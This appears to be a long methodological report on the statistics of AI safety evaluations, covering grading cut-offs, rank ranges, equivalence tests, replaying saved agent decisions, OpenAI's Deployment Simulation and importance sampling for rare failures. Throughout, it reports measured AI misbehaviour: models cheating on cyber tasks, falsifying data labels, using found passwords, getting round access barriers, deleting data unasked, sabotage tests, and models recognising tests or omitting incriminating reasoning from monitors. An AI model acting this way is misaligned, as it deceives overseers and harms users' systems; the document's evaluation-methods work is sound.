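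AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, uses fixed grades. Its first version sends a chatbot 12,000 hidden prompts in twelve hazard categories and grades it by the share of responses that violate the benchmark's rules. "Excellent" requires a violation rate below 0.1%. The other grades compare the chatbot with a reference system built from existing models. A chatbot earns "Very Good" with fewer than half as many violations as the reference, "Good" with half to one and a half times as many, "Fair" with up to three times as many, and "Poor" with more than that.

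Grades defined this way still depend on chance near a cut-off. A rate below 0.1% means at most 11 violations in 12,000 prompts. Under the binomial model, a chatbot with a true rate of 0.12% would stay within that limit about 23% of the time, and one with a true rate of 0.08% would exceed it about 26% of the time. A single hazard category averages 1,000 prompts, so one violation is enough to lose the top grade. A chatbot whose true rate is 0.05%, half the cut-off, would have at least one violation in a category of that size in about 39% of tests.

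Engineers who check manufactured parts against a tolerance allow for measurement error by adding a guard band, a safety margin inside the limit. A grader could do the same by requiring the upper end of the confidence interval, not just the observed rate, to be below the cut-off. With 12,000 prompts and a one-sided 95% limit, "Excellent" would then allow 6 violations instead of 11. This stricter rule would also deny the grade to more chatbots that deserve it. Another option is to report both possible grades when the interval crosses a cut-off.

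### Rank ranges on published results

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which users vote between two anonymous answers, has long allowed for chance in its ranks. Under the rule described in *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang et al., 2024), a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval is better than its own, so several models can share first place. Applied to the Wilson intervals of the five-model example, the rule puts A, B, C and D joint first and E third. This is each model's most favourable rank in the table of rank sets, so a reader who saw only "joint first" beside D would not learn that D could also be last.

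Published safety tests rarely give even that much. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) tested seven open models with 250 attack prompts each and found significant differences between 14 of the 21 pairs, without correcting for multiple comparisons. Applying Holm's method to Fisher's test on the paper's totals leaves nine significant pairs, six of which involve Mistral-7B.

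| Model | Judged harmful | Naive rank | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 17.2% | 1 | 1 to 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.4% | 2 | 1 to 5 |
| Phi-4-14B | 20.0% | 3 | 1 to 6 |
| Gemma2-9B | 26.0% | 4 | 1 to 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.2% | 5 | 2 to 6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.8% | 6 | 3 to 6 |
| Mistral-7B | 62.0% | 7 | 7 |

Every model received the same prompts, so comparing their results prompt by prompt might separate more of them. But the rank ranges account only for chance, and the choice of judge matters at least as much here. The 62.0% figure counts partial answers as harmful. A cruder judge, which looked for stock refusal phrases, scored Mistral-7B at 39.6%, level with Llama-3.2-3B and just below Llama-3.1-8B at 40.8%. Using that judge would remove the only certain rank in the table. Niloy and Rahaman give good reasons to distrust it, including that it counted at least 80 refusals as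 successful attacks because they contained curly apostrophes. But they had not yet checked the better judge against human labels, and that judge was a version of Phi-4, one of the models in the test.

Differences in set-up can also change scores by more than the gaps between the top models. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) notes that a few percentage points often separate the leading models on coding benchmarks. In Anthropic's experiments, changing only the infrastructure configuration moved scores by more than that. Where testers know of an effect this large, they should put models whose scores differ by less than the effect in one band, even if thousands of trials have made the difference statistically significant.

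### The dispute over score banding in hiring

Industrial psychologists have long debated the use of bands in hiring. American employers who hired strictly in order of test score often hired few minority applicants. *Statistical Implications of Six Methods of Test Score Use in Personnel Selection* (Cascio, Outtz, Zedeck and Goldstein, 1991) proposed bands as an alternative. Applicants whose scores do not differ reliably from the top score form a band, and the employer chooses among them on other grounds, such as experience or the diversity of the workforce.

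The width of the band comes from the test's reliability r, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. With a standard deviation of SD, the standard error of a difference between two scores is

SED = SD × √(2(1 − r))

and the band is 1.96 times as wide. For a test with a standard deviation of 10 and a reliability of 0.9, that is 8.8 points. If the top score is 95, everyone down to 87 is in the band. In a sliding band, the range moves down once the employer has hired the top scorer, so new applicants come into consideration.

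Schmidt replied in the same journal that year with *Why All Banding Procedures in Personnel Selection Are Logically Flawed*. He argued that if 95 and 87 count as the same because the difference is not significant, then so do 87 and 79, and so on down the list. Applied consistently, the rule would make all applicants equal and hiring random. Employers avoid that only by measuring every difference from the top score. An applicant with 86 then loses out to one with 87 over a single point, a difference the method treats as meaningless.

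Schmidt also argues that because job performance tends to rise steadily with test scores, the higher scorer is more likely to be the better worker, however small the gap. At a reliability of 0.9, the best estimate of the true difference between scores of 95 and 87 is about 7 points, but a band treats it as zero. An employer who ignores that difference will, on average, hire slightly worse workers.

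Defenders of banding answered that employers have legitimate aims besides predicted performance. A small expected loss on one measure can be worth accepting for a gain on another, and a band limits the size of that loss. In a 2001 case about promotions in the Chicago fire department, a federal appeals court compared banding to letter grades in schools and found nothing wrong with it in principle.

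Schmidt is right that a non-significant difference is no reason to estimate the difference as zero, and that "same as" judgements cannot be chained. Neither point counts against using bands to report a test, because overlapping letters mean only that the test did not separate C from either A or E, not that C equals both. His argument about the better bet does apply to anyone who must pick one model, which is the reason to publish the counts next to the bands.

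### Are the edges of bands any better than ranks?

Chance can also move the edges of bands. If E had failed 14 trials instead of 12, Holm's method would have separated it from C, and C would have lost its second letter. Near an edge, then, a band is no more reliable than a rank. But a ranking of five models has four boundaries, one between each pair of neighbours, however close they are. Fixed grades have only a few boundaries, and their positions don't depend on the results, so most models will usually be some way from one. When C's letters change from "a, b" to "a", the reader correctly learns that the evidence against E got a little stronger, whereas a change from second place to first suggests that one model overtook another.

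Bands also discard information. The letters do not show that the evidence separating A from D (p = 0.12) is much stronger than the evidence separating A from B (p = 1). A later researcher who wants to pool several tests needs the counts, because letters cannot be added up. A table with four short columns for the count, the number of trials, the interval and the letters keeps all of this information.

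The more serious danger is that readers take "same band" to mean "equally safe". A very small test puts every model in the same band, so a developer with an unsafe model could benefit from running fewer trials. To claim that two models are equally safe, a tester needs an equivalence test. In the usual procedure, called two one-sided tests, the tester first sets a margin, which is the largest difference that would not matter in practice. The tester then tries to rule out, at the 5% level, that the first model is worse than the second by more than the margin, and runs a separate test for the reverse. Both tests succeed when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin.

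For B and C, with 1 and 3 failures in 40 trials, Newcombe's method gives a 90% interval from −4.1 to 15.0 points for the difference in failure rates. With a margin of 5 points, the test was too small to show either that the models differ or that they are equivalent. If both had a true failure rate of 5%, an 80% chance of showing equivalence would require about 326 trials per model for a 5-point margin and about 2,035 for a 2-point margin. Evaluators have to fix the margin in advance and justify it by the harm at stake, because a 5-point difference may be tolerable for rude replies but far too large for help with a weapon.

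### When the point estimate still matters

A buyer who must choose between B and C before more trials can separate them should take B if the price is the same, because the buyer loses nothing if the two models are in fact equal. The shared letter becomes useful when the models differ in some other way. If B were much more expensive, or had done worse in another test, two failures in 40 trials would be a poor reason to choose it.

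A team planning for harm also needs an estimated rate and its interval rather than a band's letter. For example, if it expects 10,000 uses in situations like those in the test, it needs the rate and interval to work out how many staff should review incidents. Comparing a model with a legal or contractual limit requires them too.

### AISI's counts of attempted cheating

The press ranked models by the rule-breaking rates AISI published in July 2026. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal that is outside the task's scope or against its explicit rules. Models had to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated computer system. An AI monitor read the full record of each run and flagged attempts to cheat, whether or not they succeeded.

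Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) confirms that each of the five models had 475 runs. 茄子's Chinese-language *最新安全评估报告* (2026) gives counts of 67, 60 and 54 for the three OpenAI models. For the two Anthropic models, only counts of 43 and 37 match the published percentages.

| Model | Attempts in 475 runs | Rate | Wilson interval | Letters | Possible ranks |
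|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 7.8% | 5.7% to 10.6% | a | 1 to 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43 | 9.1% | 6.8% to 12.0% | a, b | 1 to 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 54 | 11.4% | 8.8% to 14.5% | a, b | 1 to 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60 | 12.6% | 9.9% to 15.9% | a, b | 1 to 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67 | 14.1% | 11.3% to 17.5% | b | 2 to 5 |

Three of the ten pairs have p-values below 0.05: GPT-5.4 against Mythos Preview (0.003), GPT-5.6 Sol against Mythos Preview (0.019) and GPT-5.4 against Opus 4.7 (0.020). After Holm's correction, only the difference between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview remains significant. The headline of the Chinese article calls GPT-5.4 the worst offender, but GPT-5.4 does not differ significantly from GPT-5.6 Sol (p = 0.57).

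In an equivalence test with a 5-point margin, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview are equivalent on this measure, because the 90% interval for their difference runs from −1.7 to 4.2 points. The interval for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 runs from −0.9 to 5.5 points. It includes zero and extends past 5, so the results establish neither a difference between those two models nor their equivalence at that margin.

AISI did not rank the models from these figures. It concluded that cheating did not clearly rise or fall with capability and that training methods probably shape it. The data separate only one pair of models in ten, so they were unlikely to reveal a trend with capability, and the lack of a clear one is weak evidence that none exists. Pooling the runs by developer gives some support to the conclusion about training methods. OpenAI's models attempted to cheat in 181 of 1,425 runs (12.7%) and Anthropic's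 in 80 of 950 (8.4%), with a p-value of about 0.001. The results themselves suggested this grouping, so it needs a fresh test before anyone relies on it.

All these calculations treat the runs as independent, which they probably were not. According to The Decoder, AISI's suite contains 95 hacking tasks. Five runs of each would make exactly 475, though AISI doesn't say that the total arose this way. If it did, and results on the same task had a correlation of 0.5, the design effect would be 3. The p-value for GPT-5.4 against Mythos Preview would rise from 0.003 to about 0.07, and no two models could be told apart. But both models presumably faced the same tasks. If their results varied across tasks in the same way, comparing them task by task would remove that variation, and the p-value would fall to about 0.00001. We can't tell from the totals which scenario is closer to the truth.

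The monitor may also have caught some models more reliably than others. AISI describes its rates as lower bounds because the monitor can miss attempts. The monitor relied partly on the models' written reasoning, but AISI did not have full access to that reasoning for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 wrote none in 87% of the cases where it cheated. If attempts are harder to spot without reasoning, the published rates understate the true rates more for these three models than for the other two.

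Four months later, Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledged that "safer than its predecessor" means only that a model scored better on a set of tests someone built. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that the company advises developers to publish the statistical uncertainty of their results, check AI judges against human experts and document the configuration so that others can reproduce a test. It also wants tests to measure refusals of harmless requests alongside compliance with harmful ones. Each model would then have two rates, and a model that refuses everything would come first on one and last on the other, so a single rank would hide the trade-off. The most useful addition to AISI's comparison would be a table of attempts by task and model, which would let any reader run the paired test.

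## What does replaying one decision many times show?

A table of attempts by task and model would still contain only a few runs of each task, too few to show whether one recorded attempt was a fluke or something the model does regularly in that situation. Replaying the decision many times from its saved state answers this narrower question.

### How a replay works

1. The tester saves everything that could affect the choice: the full transcript with the outputs of every tool, the sampling settings, and the state of the environment, such as files, accounts and running programs.
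2. The tester restores a fresh copy of that state and checks it against the original.
3. The model continues from there K times, each time with a new random seed and its own copy of the environment.
4. A judge labels each continuation as unsafe or not.
5. The tester divides the number of unsafe continuations by K and computes an interval.

Suppose a model finds an administrator's password during a task and uses it without permission. In 200 replays from just before that moment, it uses the password 6 times, a rate of 3% with a Wilson interval of 1.4% to 6.4%. A newer version, replayed 200 times from the same state, never uses the password, which gives an interval of 0% to 1.9%. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.03 for the difference, so the newer version is probably safer at this decision point.

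The binomial model suits replay better than it suits most safety tests, because the continuations differ only in their random draws. But with eight replays instead of 200, a model whose true rate of unsafe action is 3% would have a 78% chance of showing no unsafe action.

The result also depends on where the tester cuts the transcript. Many models write out their reasoning before they act. If the saved transcript ends after the sentence in which the model decides to use the password, nearly every continuation will use it. If it ends before the reasoning starts, the continuations show how often the model makes that decision.

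For agents, restoring the environment can be the hardest step. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) restarted coding agents from the middle of failed runs. They re-ran each agent's recorded commands in order in a fresh container (an isolated copy of the computer system). After each command they compared the output and changed files with the original record, ignoring harmless differences such as timestamps, and dropped the run at the first real mismatch. They could rebuild 70 of 94 runs, and the others failed because they printed values that changed from one execution to the next. Rates measured this way apply only to runs that a tester can rebuild, which may involve simpler environments than the rest.

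### What the interval covers

The interval of 1.4% to 6.4% describes one model at one saved state under one group of settings. More replays would narrow the interval but wouldn't show how the model behaves in other situations. The newer version's result of 0 in 200 is limited in the same way. If the developer trained that version on this situation, the result may not hold in a slightly different one.

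A test from GPT-6 Astra's system card shows how much a small change in situation can matter. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, ran the model 10,000 times on one simulated research task. OpenAI reports that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of those runs, which gives a narrow Wilson interval of 0.11% to 0.27%. In another 20,000 runs, the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, and Astra falsified nothing. Chance can't plausibly account for that difference (p < 0.00001), so the explanation changed the rate. GPT-5.6 Sol falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs of the original task, so 100 runs were plenty to separate it from Astra, but only on that task.

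### Replaying one action or the rest of the task

A tester can stop each replay after the model's next action or let it run to the end of the task. In the password example, suppose 6 of the 200 continuations use the password at once, and another 10 try something safe first and use it later. The measured rate is 3% if the tester stops after the next action and 8% if every replay runs to the end. Stopping early uses less compute and makes labelling easier, but it misses attacks that take several steps.

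If the possible actions are few and short, the tester may not need to sample. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small language models on a puzzle game that lists the valid actions at each step. They read each action's probability directly from the model, which gives its rate at that decision point without sampling error. This is much harder for an agent that reasons at length before acting, because countless different texts can lead to the same unsafe action, and the tester would have to add up all their probabilities.

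A different design fixes the action and varies what happens next, to see what results from it. Mohammadi Ruzbahani (2026) did this in *Gather or Act?*, using a simulated chemical plant where a defender has to respond to faults. At each of 9,908 decision points, the simulator went back to a saved snapshot and tried 4 to 35 possible actions. It used the same random numbers for every action at a decision point, which usually reduces the effect of luck on the comparison.

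These rollouts were flawed because the snapshot includes the true cause of the fault, which the defender doesn't know. The repair that suits the true cause therefore nearly always looks best, and investigating first looks like a waste of time. Mohammadi Ruzbahani reran ambiguous cases under both possible causes and weighted the results by how likely each cause was given the evidence. Under ordinary conditions, this changed the answer about whether to investigate first in 15% of the ambiguous decisions.

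A safety replay could have the same flaw, although the study did not involve language models. Suppose an agent deletes a folder without checking for a backup, and the saved environment happens to contain one. Every replay would end without harm, even though the action was reckless given what the agent knew. A judge can avoid this problem by labeling the action itself rather than only the final outcome.

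### Finding the step where a run went wrong

A long run contains many decisions, and it isn't always obvious which one to replay. Shen and colleagues estimated an agent's chance of success from points all along a failed run, using two open models on 150 software-repair tasks. They ran eight continuations from each of several evenly spaced points, added more where the success rate seemed to fall, and ran 32 in total on each side of the largest drop. Tracing the success rate along one failed run took 331 continuations on average.

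They also looked for a point of no return, after which the agent was almost certain to fail. A point qualified if the one-sided 95% Wilson upper limit on its success rate was below 15%, based on up to 24 continuations. Sixteen continuations without a success are enough, because the upper limit is then 14.5%. A single success in 24 raises the limit to 16.7%, so the point doesn't qualify.

Shen and colleagues then asked four AI judges to read the transcripts of one agent's 47 failed runs and mark the first mistake. Only 7 of the judges' 162 labels were at the point where the success rate dropped most. Of the 95 marked steps that the researchers tested directly, 64 showed no drop. Some of those steps may have lowered the success rate without the test detecting it, because it used as few as 16 continuations on each side. With 16, a true drop from 50% to 40% would show up as no drop in about a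 third of cases. These missed drops can't explain why so few labels were near the largest drop.

The study measured coding success, not safety, but the method would work the same way with unsafe endings in place of failed repairs. An investigator who chooses which moment to replay only by reading the transcript could easily choose one that had little effect on the outcome.

Comparing complete runs that happen to pass through the same state is a way to find important decisions with less compute. *SYNACT* (Liu, Li and Klinkner, 2026) ran each task eight times and looked for states where different actions, each appearing at least twice, led to different final results. An action that the model takes a tenth of the time has a 19% chance of appearing at least twice in eight runs, so this method will usually miss a rare unsafe choice.

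### From one state to a whole scenario

To get from the rate at a decision point to the rate for a whole scenario, the tester also needs to know how often the model reaches each state:

P(unsafe) = Σ P(reach state) × P(unsafe | state)

The sum covers every state in which the model could do something unsafe. If a run can pass through several of these states, the tester should count only its first unsafe action. P(reach state) is then the share of runs that reach that state without having done anything unsafe.

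Suppose each run of the password scenario leads to one of three situations.

| Situation | Share of runs | Unsafe rate there | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| No obstacle | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| Access denied | 8% | 3% | 0.24% |
| Access denied, password in view | 2% | 40% | 0.80% |
| Whole scenario | 100% | | 1.13% |

Most of the risk comes from a situation that only one run in fifty reaches. Replaying that situation alone gives a rate of 40%, about 35 times the rate for the whole scenario.

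Replaying a state more times doesn't reduce uncertainty about how often it occurs. If the 2% came from 4 of 200 complete runs, its Wilson interval is 0.8% to 5.0%. Even if the tester knew the 40% exactly, the last situation's contribution could be from 0.3% to 2.0%. Only additional complete runs would narrow that range.

In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, Kirk, Souly and colleagues ran two tests that correspond roughly to the two factors in the sum. In the first, they gave four Claude models safety research to do, with opportunities to sabotage it but no prompting to do so, and none of the models did. In the second, they placed the models in the middle of runs where, as AISI describes it, the earlier reasoning and actions were already the start of an attempt at sabotage. This test measures what a model would do if something else, such as another agent or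 an attacker, had already set such an attempt in motion. A high rate of sabotage in the second test would be worrying, but would not mean that the model starts such attempts itself.

Some percentages in Astra's system card also apply only to a particular kind of situation. In one test, each run begins just after the model has met a barrier, such as a message denying access. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. To estimate rates for everyday work, a reader would have to multiply these figures by how often real tasks meet such barriers. OpenAI adds that the test covers mainly low-stakes situations and leaves out safeguards that would probably stop many of the attempts.

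### Decisions saved because they went wrong

Investigators often choose which decisions to replay by looking at failures. In July 2026, AISI found that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one security challenge. Replaying decisions from those 10 runs could show how likely the agents were to do the same again from the same points, but not how often the problem occurs in the challenge as a whole. The best estimate of that overall rate is still 10 in 122, or 8.2% averaged over the models tested, with a Wilson interval of 4.5% to 14.4%.

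The gap between the two rates can be large. Suppose a model passes through 1,000 decision points, of which 980 have an unsafe rate of 0.1% and 20 have a rate of 50%. The average rate is 1.1%, so the model will do something unsafe at about 11 points, and about 10 of those will be among the risky 20. If the tester replays only those 11 points, the average rate will be about 46%. Selection has no such effect when every decision point has the same rate, but a tester can't assume that in advance.

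The replay count should exclude the original unsafe action. The tester saved the point because that action occurred, so including it biases the estimated rate upward. If the true rate at a saved point is 1% and the tester replays it 20 times, the replays alone give an average estimate of 1%. Adding the original failure raises that average to 5.7%. The original failure shows only that the rate is above zero.

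A similar bias arises when testers use replays to choose a decision point and then count the same replays in the result. Shen and colleagues measured the largest drop with 32 continuations, including the first eight, which they had used to find it. In 34 of the 47 runs, the extra continuations shrank that drop so much that another drop, not yet retested, became the largest. Testers can avoid this bias by choosing the point with one set of replays and measuring it with a fresh set.

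*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, shows how much selecting prompts can change a measured rate. On an OpenAI test made of real prompts on which earlier models misbehaved, GPT-5.4 produced harassing content in 21% of the harassment cases. In live use, it did so in only 63 of every 100,000 replies, a rate about 330 times lower. Rates on selected prompts can also move in the opposite direction from rates in live use. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the rate of help with violent crime rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on the selected prompts but fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000 in live use.

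### OpenAI's Deployment Simulation

The alternative is to choose decision points at random from real use. OpenAI's method, Deployment Simulation, takes conversations that users had with the previous model, cuts each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and has the new model write the next reply. An AI grader then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, OpenAI grades live conversations the same way to check the forecasts made from the simulated replies. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a total of about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

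This amounts to replaying each of a very large number of decision points once. The more common a situation is, the more often it appears in the sample, so the average estimates the weighted sum without anyone having to list the states. One reply per conversation reveals almost nothing about any particular decision. The method also replaces only one reply, so it doesn't show how the rest of the conversation between the user and the new model would have gone.

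OpenAI compared forecasts for nine kinds of forbidden content across three changes of model, giving 27 cases. In 13 of them, the live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment Simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of those 13 (92%), and the test with selected prompts did so in 7 (54%).

The two methods disagreed on five of the 13 cases, and Deployment Simulation was right in all five, which gives a p-value of 0.06 on McNemar's test. Three of the five concerned extremist content. In those cases the selected prompts produced no failures from either model and so predicted no change, which counted as wrong. Without those three cases, Deployment Simulation was right on 9 of 10 and the selected prompts on 7. Over all 27 cases, Deployment Simulation was right on 20 and the selected prompts on 16. Deployment Simulation may well be the better guide, but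 13 cases are too few to establish that.

The forecasts of actual rates had a median error of a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, however, Williams and colleagues found no evidence that the simulation did better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, including 8 of the 11 whose rates had changed a lot.

The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents the result as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the live rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. If the forecast came from 200,000 replies, roughly the number of GPT-5.2 conversations in the study, it was based on about 3 cases, and its Wilson interval would be 0.5 to 4.4 per 100,000, far below the live rate. Williams and colleagues attribute the error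 mainly to differences between the replay environment and the live system, which an interval computed from the replays can't account for.

### Histories that another model wrote

Deployment Simulation also puts the new model into conversations its predecessor helped to write, which can distort the result in either direction. A careful model might never have opened the file that contains a password. If the saved history shows that it did, the model faces a choice it would rarely meet on its own. It may also imitate the habits it sees in the earlier replies. A more capable model might get into situations its predecessor never reached, which the saved histories would not include.

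Williams and colleagues measured the effect by having GPT-5.4 continue both GPT-5.2's conversations and its own in the same replay environment. They estimate that with a perfectly realistic environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. That is much smaller than the 21-fold miss, but larger than many differences testers try to detect. The two models are closely related and come from the same developer, so the effect could be greater between models that work in very different ways.

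Conversations from a different group of users cause errors too. Williams and colleagues tried 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent conversations from OpenAI's own users. An outside tester could still use WildChat to get a rough estimate without access to private data.

To replay an agent's decision, the tester has to recreate the environment as well as the conversation. OpenAI can't let an unreleased model act on live systems, so another AI model simulates the tools' responses. To test how realistic the simulations were, OpenAI had a model try to tell a real continuation from a simulated one. At first it mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing, once the simulator had the original record,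 a copy of the code from the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

### Severe flags in 54,218 tasks

OpenAI used this method to compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on records of its employees' coding work. Each model continued the same 54,218 tasks once. A monitoring model flagged severe actions, which are those a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. It flagged Astra 34 times (0.063%) and Sol 73 times (0.135%).

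If the two models were equally likely to receive a flag, a split of the 107 flags at least as uneven as 34 to 73 would have a probability of about 0.0002. The estimated reduction is 53%, with a 95% interval from 30% to 69%. A paired test would leave out any tasks on which both models received a flag, which could only make the split more uneven, so the p-value can't be higher than about 0.0002. Tasks from the same project may resemble each other, but the resulting design effect would have to reach around 3.5 before the result stopped being significant.

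The monitor is a greater source of doubt. At rates this low, a monitor that wrongly flagged one safe task in 2,000 would add about 27 false flags to each model's count and make the gap look smaller than it is. Missed actions could make the gap look larger, because the monitor relied on the models' written reasoning and OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. If the monitor was less than half as likely to catch a severe action by Astra as one by Sol, the two models could be equally prone to such actions. Astra also received more flags than Sol in one category, searching for credentials.

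### When a model recognises a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Replay doesn't average this out, because any clue in the saved state that it is a test is present in every continuation. Two hundred replays of an obviously artificial situation give a precise estimate of how the model behaves in that situation, which may not match how it behaves in real use.

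Real conversations contain fewer clues that suggest a test than standard tests do. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify records as tests or real use, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of live conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with 99% to 100% for six groups of standard tests. AISI found that after it improved its test software, models could no longer reliably distinguish ordinary tasks run in that software from real use, but they could still recognise safety tests from the tasks themselves.

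Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks, and Sol's did in 2.8%. Test awareness can't easily explain Astra's lower count of severe flags. If Astra had behaved perfectly in those 9.6% of tasks and exactly like Sol in the rest, its count would have been about 10% lower than Sol's, assuming that severe actions were spread evenly across tasks. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed awareness, Astra still had 57% fewer flags than Sol.

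These checks detect a model's awareness of being tested only if the model writes it down. In Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned being tested in 41% of samples at one reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way, given those rates and its short testing time. The same caution applies to the 17 failures in 10,000 runs, however narrow their interval is.

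## How can an unsafe action too rare to observe be estimated?

A model that acts unsafely in 0.1% of its decisions has an 82% chance of taking no unsafe action in 200 replays. Its chance of at least one unsafe action in 1,000 independent decisions is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. A widely used model can make that many decisions quickly, so a few hundred replays without an unsafe action are weak evidence that it will be safe in wide use. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare behaviors* gives the example of a jailbreak that looks entirely ineffective after thousands of attempts in a test but works after about a million in deployment.

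Researchers have developed several ways to estimate the rate of a very rare unsafe action without running millions of trials. Each replaces the missing trials with an assumption, so the estimate's accuracy depends on how well that assumption holds.

### From one decision to many

If a model acts unsafely with probability p at each decision and the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one unsafe action in N decisions is

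1 − (1 − p)^N

Putting an upper limit on p into this formula gives an upper limit on the chance of at least one failure in N decisions. By the rule of three, 300 trials without a failure put p below about 1%. Over 1,000 decisions, that gives an upper limit of 99.996%, which rules out almost nothing. To show with 95% confidence that the chance over 1,000 decisions is below 5%, a tester must show that p is below about 1 in 19,500, which takes about 58,400 trials without a failure.

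A simpler upper limit on the chance of any unsafe action in N decisions is N × p, which holds even when the decisions are not independent. If every decision has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of going wrong, the chance of any unsafe action in 1,000 decisions is at most 1%. The limit on p must apply to the decisions that arise in deployment, so a limit estimated by replaying one saved state works only if every decision is like the one in that state.

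Unsafe actions that share a cause are concentrated in fewer deployments than independent ones. Suppose each deployment involves 1,000 decisions, and in one deployment out of 1,000 a misleading instruction file makes the model act unsafely on every decision, while it acts safely in the rest. The average rate is 0.1% per decision and the expected number of unsafe actions is one per deployment, the same as if each decision independently had a 0.1% chance of being unsafe. But the chance that a given deployment has any unsafe action is 0.1%, instead of the 63% given by the independence formula. Incidents are therefore rarer and far larger than the formula implies.

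### Importance sampling

To estimate a rate of 1 in 10,000 with a standard error of 10% of its value, a tester needs about a million ordinary trials. Importance sampling, which engineers and financial analysts have long used for rare events, can reduce that number greatly. The tester changes the model so that it misbehaves more often, samples from the changed model, and corrects for the change by giving each output a weight. The weight is the probability of that output under the original model divided by its probability under the changed one. If p(y) and q(y) are those two probabilities, the estimate from n samples is

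estimated rate = (1/n) × Σ p(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ)

where the sum includes only the unsafe outputs.

Suppose an agent can wrongly delete a file either directly (route A) or by running a script (route B).

| Route | Original model | Changed model that covers both routes | Changed model that nearly misses B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: direct deletion | 1 in 100,000 | 3% | 30% |
| B: deletion by script | 9 in 100,000 | 27% | 0.003% |
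| Either route | 10 in 100,000 | 30% | 30% |

The changed model that covers both routes makes each route 3,000 times more likely, so every unsafe output has a weight of 1/3,000. In 100 samples, about 30 are unsafe, and the estimate is (30 × 1/3,000) / 100, or 1 in 10,000, which is the true rate. About 233 samples are enough to reduce the standard error to 10% of the rate.

The other changed model is unsafe just as often, but almost always by route A. Each route A output has a weight of 1/30,000, so 30 of them in 100 samples give an estimate of 1 in 100,000, which is ten times too low. The usual 95% interval would run from about 0.7 to 1.3 in 100,000 and miss the true rate. Route B turns up in about one test in 330. A single route B output has a weight of 3 and raises the estimate to about 3%, which is about 300 times too high. The estimate is correct on average over all possible tests, but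 nearly every individual test makes the unsafe action look much rarer than it is.

This problem is worse for language models because an output's weight is the product of the probability ratios for all its tokens. If the changed model gives each of 50 tokens a probability only 10% lower than the original does, the weight is 1/0.9^50, or 194.

Making a model misbehave more often can also be useful without any weighting. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts* distinguishes amplification that reveals rare behaviours from methods that estimate their probability. Amplification alone can show that a behaviour is possible, but not how often it occurs in the original model.

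### A test on 319 rare events

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, built the changed model by training. At each of 300 steps, the model generated 128 outputs. The training then raised a score linked to the rare event and penalised the model for moving away from the original's token probabilities. An automatic rule strengthened the penalty when a few outputs accounted for most of the total weight.

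The score doesn't have to define the event exactly. For example, to estimate how often an agent gains extra permissions and then deletes data, a tester could train the model towards issuing the delete command, which the event requires. Too broad a score wastes samples on harmless outputs, while one that leaves out some routes to the event leads to the collapse described above, which the penalty can't repair.

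The researchers needed events whose true rates they could find independently. In most cases, the event was a chosen token appearing somewhere in a text of 10 to 50 tokens. In an ordinary run, they could add up the model's probability of writing that token at each step until it appeared, so even runs without the token helped them estimate the rate. About a million runs gave precise rates for events as rare as 1 in a billion. Counting appearances of an event that rare would have taken about 100 billion runs to get a standard error of 10% of the rate. They also tested combinations of three words, and texts that a simple classifier scored as profane. The models were GPT-2 Small, with about 120 million parameters, and Gemma-2, with about 2.6 billion.

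These results for GPT-2 Small show how many samples each method needed for 95% of its repeated estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true rate. The first row gives typical values for ten events.

| Event | True rate | Ordinary samples | Importance samples, after training | Computing cost of ordinary sampling relative to the new method, with training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token in a text of 50 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 92 million | 1,103 | 949 times |
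| Three words in a set order | 1.25 in a million | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 times |
| Three words in any order | 3.7 in a million | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 times |
| Three common words in a set order | 2.6 in 1,000 | 1,156 | 96 | 0.017 times |

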